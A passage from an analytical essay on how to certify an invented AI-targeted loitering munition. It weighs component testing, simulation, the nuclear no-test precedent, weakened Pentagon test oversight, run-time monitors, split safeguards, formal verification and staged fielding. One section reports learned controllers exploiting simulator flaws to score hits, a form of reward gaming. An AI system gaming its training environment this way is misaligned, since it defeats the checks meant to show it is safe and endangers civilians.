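To keep the total below 1 in 10,000, testers could allow each piece an error probability of 1 in 70,000. They would then need about 346,000 error-free tests of each piece to be 95% confident that all seven limits hold. That is impossible with live munitions, but a bench that checks an electronic connection 1,000 times a minute would finish in less than six hours. For pieces that can be tested this quickly, validation by parts avoids the 3/m limit that applies to paired live runs. The airframe is too expensive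 to test so often, so testers would have to draw on physical law to validate it.

The calculation depends on a complete list of pieces and on testing each piece with the inputs it will receive in use. Suppose the camera passes its test on a steady bench and the recognition software passes on sharp images. In a dive, the airframe shakes and blurs the image. The connection transmits the blurred image correctly, and the munition attacks the wrong vehicle even though every piece passed its test.

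Recorded images also leave out feedback. When the real munition turns, its camera view changes, which affects its next decision. A small error early in the dive can therefore grow, and testing single images won't reveal this.

Developers may compress learned software to fit the munition's small computer, so testing the full version on a large computer does not validate the compressed one. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires evaluators to consider how such changes could affect the software once it is installed.

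Manual 5000.102 warns that separately accredited models can produce incorrect results when combined, because they may be built on different assumptions about their inputs and outputs. CNAS cautions that technical measures of a module or a whole system may not correlate directly with operational performance. Validating the parts separately can reduce the number of live runs of the complete munition, but testers still need some live runs to look for faults that appear only when the parts work together.

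### Smooth behaviour between tested points

Testers often have live results at two wind speeds and want to trust the simulator at a third. Whether they should depends on how the simulator's error changes from one speed to another. A simulator may correctly predict a sudden change in the munition's behaviour but get a gradual one wrong.

Let L be the fastest rate at which the error can change as conditions change. Each tested point then limits the error elsewhere:

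error at a new point ≤ error at a tested point + L × distance between them

Suppose the simulator misjudges where the munition lands by 0.5 metres in a wind of 5 metres per second and by 0.8 metres in a wind of 15. If the error changes by at most 0.1 metres for each metre per second of wind, it cannot exceed 1 metre in a wind of 10. At 25, outside the tested range, the limit rises to 1.8 metres.

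L is hard to justify. Two live results cannot show that nothing unusual happens between them, so engineers need either a physical argument or many closely spaced tests. The assumption fails at thresholds, such as when a wing stalls or a camera switches from its day setting to its night setting.

Closely spaced tests become impractical as the number of factors grows. With five settings per factor, testing every combination of three factors takes 125 live runs and costs $25 million. Testing ten factors this way takes almost 10 million runs and costs about $2 trillion. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems lists about ten weather factors alone, including humidity, sun angle and visibility, and says that the possible conditions and scenarios could easily number in the billions or trillions.

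Testers can use the simulator to look for sudden changes in the munition's decisions by increasing the haze in very small steps. If the software's confidence that an ambulance is a tank jumps from 20% to 95% between two steps, testers have no reason to assume that its decisions change smoothly there. Finding no jump is weaker evidence, because real images may contain patterns that the simulated ones lack.

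### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

The American nuclear stockpile is the strongest precedent for certification beyond live data. The United States last conducted an explosive nuclear test in September 1992, and its weapons laboratories have assessed the stockpile every year since without one.

The US nuclear weapons laboratories started with an exceptional record of measurements from more than 1,000 nuclear tests, covering many types of weapon. They have also kept the nuclear parts of today's weapons close to designs they tested before 1992. They take some weapons apart each year to look for ageing and continue to run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

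Large computer codes connect these data to a full explosion by solving equations for the movement of material, the flow of radiation and the nuclear reactions. Physicists know the main equations well but are less certain of some inputs, such as how plutonium behaves under extreme pressure. Designers adjusted factors in older codes so that the codes matched past tests. Under the rule in Manual 5000.102, agreement with those same tests would not validate the codes.

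The laboratories use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties to decide whether the remaining doubt matters. In a modern nuclear weapon, the first stage must release enough energy to set off the second. The margin, M, is the energy designers expect minus the minimum needed. The uncertainty, U, covers possible errors in both figures. In invented units, if designers expect 10 and the second stage needs 7, the margin is 3. If the uncertainty is 1, M/U is 3, so the weapon should work even if the margin is off by the full uncertainty.

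This ratio is reliable only if the estimate of U is, and that estimate depends partly on expert judgement. The two laboratories that design nuclear explosives therefore check each other's work. In the 2000s, committees from JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, and from the National Academies reviewed the method. Both supported it but wanted the laboratories to handle uncertainties more clearly and consistently.

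Outside scientists still dispute some of the assumptions. In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) report that leading scientists say the problem that new pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, are meant to fix does not exist.

In 2025, President Trump called for nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) explain in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. Experts quoted by Losey (2025) in *Experts* warned that a return to full tests would lead other nations to do the same and give them a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. Their warning implies that the old American test data are still valuable. In September, the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for the warheads, carried out an underground experiment in Nevada using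 only chemical explosives to improve the detection of nuclear tests.

A munition with learned targeting resembles these weapons in some ways. Testers cannot stage the most dangerous event, a dive among real people, but they can test parts of that event, and physics describes much of what happens. The differences mostly concern the munition's decisions.

| | Nuclear stockpile | Invented loitering munition |
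|---|---|---|
| Full live tests | More than 1,000 | 100 for one software version |
| Equations for the untested event | Largely known | Known for flight and light, but not for learned decisions |
| Changes since live testing | Kept small | Retraining may change any decision |
| Margin | A physical quantity | A confidence score whose error nobody can limit |
| Enemy influence | Little effect on the physics inside the weapon | Can try to deceive the camera |

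The method of margins would work for some of the munition's requirements. Suppose it must clear an ambulance by at least 20 metres after breaking off an attack. If the simulator predicts 50 metres and errors in wind, drag and timing add up to at most 10 metres, the margin is 30 metres and the ratio of margin to error is 3.

The same method fails for recognition. If the munition attacks at 90% confidence and no simulated ambulance scores above 40%, the margin appears to be 50 percentage points. But an unfamiliar roof marking might raise a real ambulance's score to 95%. No equation limits how far the score can move, so testers have no value for U and cannot calculate the ratio. Developers could require 99% confidence before an attack, much as weapons designers can increase a physical margin, but they would not know how much safety this added.

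The precedent shows that a government will certify weapons on this basis when it has a large test record and strong outside review. But no full test has checked the laboratories' conclusions since 1992, so the absence of known failures is weak evidence that the codes are accurate.

### Flight, sensors and learned decisions

Flight dynamics often meet the conditions for extrapolation. The equations are well established, engineers can measure the coefficients, and the forces usually change gradually except in known danger zones such as a stall. The X-62A dogfights are recent evidence of this, because the safety pilots would probably have had to take over if the simulated F-16 had flown very differently from the real one. But that programme had decades of F-16 flight data, and its engineers reworked the software extensively during it.

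A new munition has no such history, and other kinds of movement are harder to model. The difficulty of simulating contact between feet and ground, for example, may partly explain why the simulator predicted so little about Luo and colleagues' four-legged robot. Joining simulations to live systems is also complicated, the guidebook notes, because widely used simulation programs handle rotation differently. If one model uses a positive angle for nose up and another uses it for nose down, a munition simulated with both will dive when it should climb, even if each model is correct on its own.

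Sensor models sometimes meet the conditions. The physics of light is well known, and engineers can measure a camera's blur and noise on a bench. They know much less about what the camera will see, such as a muddy ambulance through smoke. The driving simulator that Luo and colleagues used predicted live results closely, but it rebuilt scenes from real driving logs. By contrast, Lockheed Martin's laboratories could not reproduce the F-35's real targets. A programme therefore has a better case for trusting a sensor model where it has already measured the scenery, even if the munition has never flown there.

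Learned decisions rarely meet the conditions. According to the guidebook, learned components may have "no underlying physics model able to consistently predict outputs", so testers need to test the whole system extensively. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that seems to recognise stop signs but stops whenever it sees a certain shade of red. Such a vehicle could pass every test in a simulator where only stop signs are red.

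Researchers have known for more than a decade that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a learned classifier give a different answer. Good overall agreement between simulated and live results offers little reassurance, because a simulator can still miss the effects of small differences, as one did in the robot-arm experiment by Badithela and colleagues.

Retraining weakens the case further. Manual 5000.101 notes that training repeatedly on the same data can produce different models. Even if testers showed that one version responds smoothly to haze, the next might not.

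Software trained in a simulator may also learn to exploit the simulator's flaws. Suppose that simulated gusts always last one second. A hand-written controller would be unaffected by this, but a munition that learns by trial and error could learn to score more hits by starting each dive one second after a gust begins. Validators might accept the wind model because its average speeds match reality, even though the munition would mistime its dives in real wind, where gusts vary in length.

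Programs trained in simulators have often found such shortcuts, for example by gaining speed from small numerical errors in the simulated physics. An error that barely affects most possible controllers can therefore greatly affect the one that training selects. Developers can reduce the problem by varying details such as the length of gusts during training. Testers can also run the finished software in a second simulator built by another team. A large drop in performance would suggest that the software relied on a flaw in the first simulator, though a good result would not rule out flaws that both share.

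Armies approve human gunners after a limited number of exercises, and they have long experience of how people who pass those exercises behave in war. They have little such experience with learned weapons, and every copy of a munition can make the same mistake. These differences weaken an objection that a defender of simulation might raise, that nobody has equations for a human gunner either.

For the munition, these differences suggest simulating the flight and testing its decisions on real images wherever possible. Surrogate aircraft can collect the images, while the simulator calculates where the munition would have flown after each decision. But if the munition turns towards a vehicle, it will soon need views that the surrogate never recorded, so the images for the rest of the dive have to be simulated.

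### Who checks the assumptions

An official can count the failures in live runs, but it is much harder to judge whether L is really 0.1, whether the list of parts is complete or whether a simulator's flaws have shaped the software. The programme staff who make these assumptions usually want the weapon approved and have spent years working with the same models, so they may overlook an error without intending to mislead. The guidebook recommends government-owned simulators that are independent of the developer, to keep evaluations unbiased.

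DOT&E's review of the Navy's argument against an Aegis test ship shows what an independent office can contribute. Such a review requires specialists, time and access to data.

DOT&E has lost much of that capacity. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and an end to contractor support, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had partly recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, according to GAO. Its air warfare group fell from 14 posts to four, then rose to six. The reorganisation also closed the directorate for emerging technologies.

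DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly for ordinary reasons such as completed testing or cancellation. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to almost six immediately after the staff cut, then fell to nearly four after the recovery. These ratios exclude military staff and contractors.

In June 2026 GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced DOT&E's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also had less secure space for classified work, and interrupted contractor support disrupted their access to test data for about two months. A letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes GAO's warning that these conditions raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented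 shortfalls". GAO did not report any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts.

DOT&E does not oversee much of the new activity. By February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster acquisition route called the middle tier. DOT&E staff told GAO that the armed services might use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. A learned weapon developed this way could depend heavily on simulated evidence without DOT&E examining the assumptions behind it.

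The Pentagon said the reorganisation was meant to remove functions that were redundant or not required by law, save $300 million a year, and improve the "lethality, readiness, and efficiency" of the armed forces. When Hegseth later announced a wider overhaul, he said he wanted to accept more risk in acquisition to reduce risk in operations. Delay can lead to deaths if troops go without a weapon they need, but fielding a weapon with an undiscovered fault increases the risk in operations. By May 2026 the Pentagon had not given Congress a required report on how the reorganisation affected testing.

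Public scrutiny has become harder too. According to POGO, DOT&E removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website on 30 July 2026. The Pentagon told Responsible Statecraft, for its article *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". An official said DOT&E had moved the reports to a restricted network. According to Terrill, readers now need an access card issued by the department.

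The concern about AI is plausible, since the reports describe weaknesses in many weapons and software can search them quickly. But removing links to old reports offers little protection. Adversaries had years to copy them, many files were still available at their old addresses on 17 August, and POGO has published an archive. Withholding future reports would protect more, but POGO points out that the law requires an unclassified annual report to be published online.

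The loss would be greatest for weapons whose approval depends on extrapolation. Manual 5000.102 requires programmes to protect validation reports that reveal a weakness an enemy could exploit, so outsiders can rarely examine the evidence for a simulator directly. The public learned of the problems with the Aegis and F-35 simulators from DOT&E's annual reports.

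## Other ways to show a low failure rate

Engineers have options besides tens of thousands of live runs and simulation, the only two considered in the argument from rare failures. They can add a simple safeguard that overrides the learned software, divide the failure-rate requirement between two safeguards and test each separately, prove parts of the software correct, or approve the weapon for fewer places and tasks.

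### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a learned controller flies the weapon while a simple monitor tracks its position, speed and next intended move. A switching rule determines when a fallback takes over with a manoeuvre that engineers have already verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback does not have to do everything the learned controller can do. For the loitering munition, it only has to turn away and come down somewhere empty.

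Fighter aircraft already carry such a system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

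The switching rule has to act before the weapon reaches a limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no braking can save it. The monitor therefore has to check whether the fallback would still work from the weapon's current position and speed. Suppose the munition flies at 100 kilometres an hour straight towards the edge of its permitted area, and its fallback is a turn at a bank angle of 45 degrees:

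turning radius = speed² / (g × tan(bank angle)) = 27.8² / (9.8 × 1) ≈ 79 metres

The fallback must start at least 79 metres from the edge. A reaction time of half a second adds 14 metres, and a tailwind of 10 metres per second adds about 50 more. A short program can repeat this calculation many times a second.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a version of this on the X-62A, the modified F-16 from the dogfights. Their system blends the two sets of commands instead of switching abruptly:

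command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

The value of λ is close to zero well inside the limits and rises to 1 at the edge. In September 2024 a human pilot tried to break limits on position, altitude and g-force. The system completed all 14 tests successfully, although the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responded in more complicated ways than the model.

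By the zero-failure formula, 14 successes show only that the system fails in fewer than 19% of such attempts. The stronger evidence is a mathematical proof that the blended commands keep the modelled aircraft within its limits. The model treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such guarantees do not hold when the real system differs significantly from its model. Engineers can allow for this by assuming the worst wind and the worst model error within a stated range, which makes the fallback start earlier.

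The monitor itself also has to be verified. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) covers monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. It describes a proof that the generated code was correct, along with randomised tests of memory use, running time and crashes. Such a proof is feasible because a monitor is far simpler than the software it supervises. The proof also remains valid after developers retrain the learned controller, whereas a count of failure-free live runs has to start again. Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the controller itself.

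The method protects only against hazards that the monitor can recognise.

| Hazard | What the monitor needs to know | Can a simple program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the permitted area | Position, speed and wind | Yes, while navigation works |
| Flying too low | Altitude and terrain | Yes |
| Attacking after an order to abort | Whether the order arrived | Yes |
| Attacking near a known hospital | Position and an up-to-date map | Yes, if the map is right |
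| Attacking an ambulance on the road | What the object is | No |

To stop the last kind of attack, the monitor would have to recognise an ambulance, which is the task the learned software was already doing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found, in tests of driving software with faulty high-level commands, that keeping the vehicle safe was not enough to keep its mission correct. The munition could likewise stay inside its area, obey every limit on height and speed, and still dive onto a bus.

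Even the hazards a monitor can check become harder to check in war. An enemy who jams GPS can make the monitor's estimate of the munition's position unreliable. Some weapons also have no safe fallback. If a ship's defensive gun stops firing because its monitor can't confirm that firing is safe, an incoming missile may hit the ship.

### Splitting the requirement

A second recogniser can still be useful if it does not have to be nearly perfect. Suppose the munition's targeting software chooses a target, and a separate safeguard can veto the attack. Then:

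P(attack on a forbidden object) = P(targeting error) × P(safeguard misses that error)

A system meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 if its targeting software chooses a forbidden object in at most 1 engagement in 100 and its safeguard misses at most 1 in 100 of those errors. Showing each rate at 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, or 598 in total, compared with 29,956 for a direct test. At $200,000 per trial, the 598 trials would cost about $120 million, and the direct test about $6 billion.

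Developers of self-driving cars have used the same reasoning. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes avoiding more than a billion hours of whole-car testing by using three sensing systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system misses a danger with probability p, the majority misses it with probability at most 3cp². The factor c is 1 for independent systems and grows as they make more of the same mistakes.

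The munition's combined failure rate depends on how well the safeguard performs when the targeting software has already made a mistake. If the safeguard misses 1 in 10 of those mistakes instead of 1 in 100, the combined rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times too high. The software rarely misidentifies a clean ambulance. It is more likely to misidentify a muddy one in haze, and the safeguard may do the same. So even if the safeguard stopped every attack in tests on 299 clean ambulances in daylight, it could still miss more than 1 in 100 of the software's actual mistakes.

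Learned systems tend to make the same mistakes. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained neural networks with different designs and separate training data to classify simple images. Even among the most diverse networks, errors had a correlation of about 0.60. If the munition's two recognisers each erred in 1% of cases with that correlation, both would err together in about 0.6% of cases, 60 times the limit.

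Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different sensor views also helped, though less than the calculation for independent systems requires. These were small academic tests, so 0.60 is not a forecast for any weapon, but they show that a programme has to measure how often its safeguards fail together. *GURU* (2026) notes that engineers of nuclear control systems worry most about software faults shared by every identical copy, and that their established defence is to use different designs. A heat sensor with hand-written rules would therefore be a more promising safeguard for the munition than a second camera with similar learned software.

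Errors that the targeting software makes by itself are the most realistic. But if it errs once in 100 engagements, testers need about 29,900 engagements to collect 299 errors, almost as many as for the direct test. Splitting the requirement therefore saves money only if testers can collect errors cheaply.

Surrogate aircraft make this possible because they can carry both sensors past real vehicles and record the data from each. Testers then run the targeting software on the recordings, find its errors and check whether the safeguard would have caught them. At the earlier prices, about 30,000 encounters would cost between $3 million and $150 million, depending on how independent the encounters within one flight are. Testers can replay the same recordings after the software is retrained, provided developers have not trained it on them. Muddying a vehicle or simulating haze produces errors more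 cheaply, but testers must then check that these errors resemble natural ones.

If each of the two claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%, so an official may be only 90% confident that both are right. Gottschalk and colleagues apply the standard correction, which raises the confidence required for each claim to 97.5%. The munition would then need 368 clean trials for each claim, or 736 in all.

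This correction is cautious if the official cares only about the combined rate. A munition at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would pass both series of 299 independent trials less than 0.3% of the time. The separate claims matter more when developers want to replace the targeting software but keep the safeguard, because only the claim about the safeguard might still apply. Even that claim needs a new check, because the new software will make different errors.

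A safeguard also stops some valid attacks. If the munition would hit 84% of valid targets without the safeguard, and the safeguard blocks 5% of those hits, the hit rate falls to 79.8%, just below the requirement. The programme must therefore test both requirements with the safeguard on.

### Formal verification

Formal verification proves mathematically that a precise statement about a system is true in every case the statement covers. It can therefore rule out rare failures without sampling. However, it is hard to find a statement about a weapon that relies on machine learning that is both useful and provable.

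In a well-known early result from 2017, researchers at Stanford University proved several properties of prototype neural networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Each network had five inputs and 300 artificial neurons. One property was that a network would not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. The proof assumed that the five inputs were correct.

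Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove a much narrower property, such as that small changes to the pixels of one image will not change the answer. For the munition, such a proof could show that slight camera noise will not make the classifier label a given picture of an ambulance as a tank, but it would not cover the same ambulance from another angle. Nobody has a mathematical definition of every image an ambulance could produce, so engineers cannot formally state what they most want to prove, that the classifier will never mistake an ambulance for a tank.

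Larger systems are also harder to verify. According to He and colleagues, the computation can grow exponentially with the system's complexity, and the methods are often too conservative to confirm that a safe system is safe. Vin and colleagues say that full verification of machines with learned components has long been intractable, and that a small change, such as fine-tuning one component, can invalidate the whole analysis.

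Both groups therefore settle for less than a complete proof. He and colleagues propose proving that the failure rate is below a stated limit, which again requires samples and realistic operating conditions. Vin and colleagues divide the system into components and state precisely what each one assumes and guarantees, so that after a change engineers need to recheck only the affected parts. If a sensor guarantee assumed in their braking example is wrong, the proof remains mathematically correct but no longer describes the car.

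For now, formal verification is most useful for the munition's simpler parts. Engineers could prove that the software never starts a dive after receiving an order to abort, or that the monitor starts the fallback early enough for the modelled aircraft. Those proofs would show that the software meets important requirements, but not how well the munition recognises vehicles.

### Narrower approval

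An official can also reduce the number of trials by approving the munition for fewer uses. The Department of Defense recommends what it calls task-based certification, similar to the way pilots earn qualifications one at a time. Testers break a mission into tasks, measure how well the system performs each one in realistic scenarios, and certify it only for those it performs well. Officials can add tasks later as the system and the evidence improve.

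Narrow approval makes it practical to include a forbidden object in every test. This saves the most where such objects are rare. On a stretch of sea where civilian vessels come into view in at most 1 engagement in 1,000, the munition could attack up to 1 in 10 of them without exceeding the overall limit. Testers would need only 29 trials, all without an attack on a civilian vessel, costing $5.8 million.

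About 3,000 independent reconnaissance observations without a civilian vessel would support that estimate of traffic. But people flee wars by sea, and fishing varies by season, so the army would have to keep watching the area and suspend the approval if traffic increased. An official might also refuse to accept a 1-in-10 chance of attacking each fishing boat that appeared, however few there were.

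Narrow approval works well with run-time assurance, because a monitor can enforce limits on location and time of day without having to recognise objects such as ambulances. A rule such as "only against tanks" is harder to enforce reliably, because it depends on the same recognition software that is in doubt.

### Staged fielding

The army could then widen the approval as it gains experience with the weapon. The Department of Defense expects future autonomous systems to need testing after they enter service, partly because many serious failures are too rare to find beforehand. It recommends continuous monitoring, regular trials in realistic scenarios, and teams that try to make the fielded system fail. In Europe the idea is still at the planning stage. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) proposes demonstrating incremental certification of defence software between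 2027 and 2029, and notes that many of the civilian methods it would use still need validation under combat conditions.

Peacetime trials of a fielded weapon produce ordinary test evidence, but combat records are much less reliable. A loitering munition destroys itself and its camera when it attacks, and jamming can cut the video link before the final seconds. The target is often in enemy territory, where the army that fired the munition cannot inspect it. Enemy reports of civilian deaths may be true, exaggerated or invented, and some deaths go unreported.

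Missing reports increase the number of engagements required. Suppose the army learns of only one in five attacks on forbidden objects. To support the limit of 1 in 10,000, it would need about 150,000 engagements with no such attack reported, instead of about 30,000. It would also have to know that the share was one in five, which is hard to establish when the other attacks go unrecorded.

Combat use also exposes people to the risk that testers could not measure. After 100 clean live runs, the munition might still attack forbidden objects in almost 3% of engagements. A first stage of 1,000 engagements could then include about 30 such attacks. Even if there were none and the army had complete records, it could conclude only that the rate was below about 0.3%, which is 30 times the limit. The people most at risk have no say in the decision and may not know that the weapon is there.

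A safer first stage would require a human operator to approve every attack. The munition would propose a target and transmit its images, and the army would record each proposal the operator rejected. Testers could then try an automatic safeguard on those rejected proposals, which would be realistic errors collected in war. They would also need to measure how often a tired or hurried operator approves a mistake. This stage depends on a working radio link, so it would provide the least evidence about heavily jammed areas, where an army most wants a weapon that can act alone.

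### Whether these methods also need simulation

Supporters of simulation can reply that most of these methods also depend on it. This is largely true of run-time assurance. Singletary and colleagues used extensive simulations to tune their fallback, and many monitors run a small simulation in flight to predict where the fallback would take the aircraft. Task-based certification also relies on simulation in practice, since the Department of Defense lists simulation tools among the resources it may require. CNAS's proposal for shared, validated tools would therefore also help programmes that use these methods.

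The reply only partly applies to splitting the requirement. Vin and colleagues used simulation for the conditions that their proofs did not cover, but the munition's testers could measure both error rates on recordings of real vehicles. Formal verification does not need simulated runs, although a proof about flight relies on a model of the aircraft and is wrong if the model is. Observations of civilian traffic and records of attacks that an operator rejected require no simulation.

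When these methods use simulation, they often need it for predictions that are easier to check. A programme can check the munition's predicted 79-metre turn in a few dozen flights, because every flight produces a measurement. It would learn almost nothing from those flights about a predicted rate of one attack on an ambulance in 10,000 engagements.
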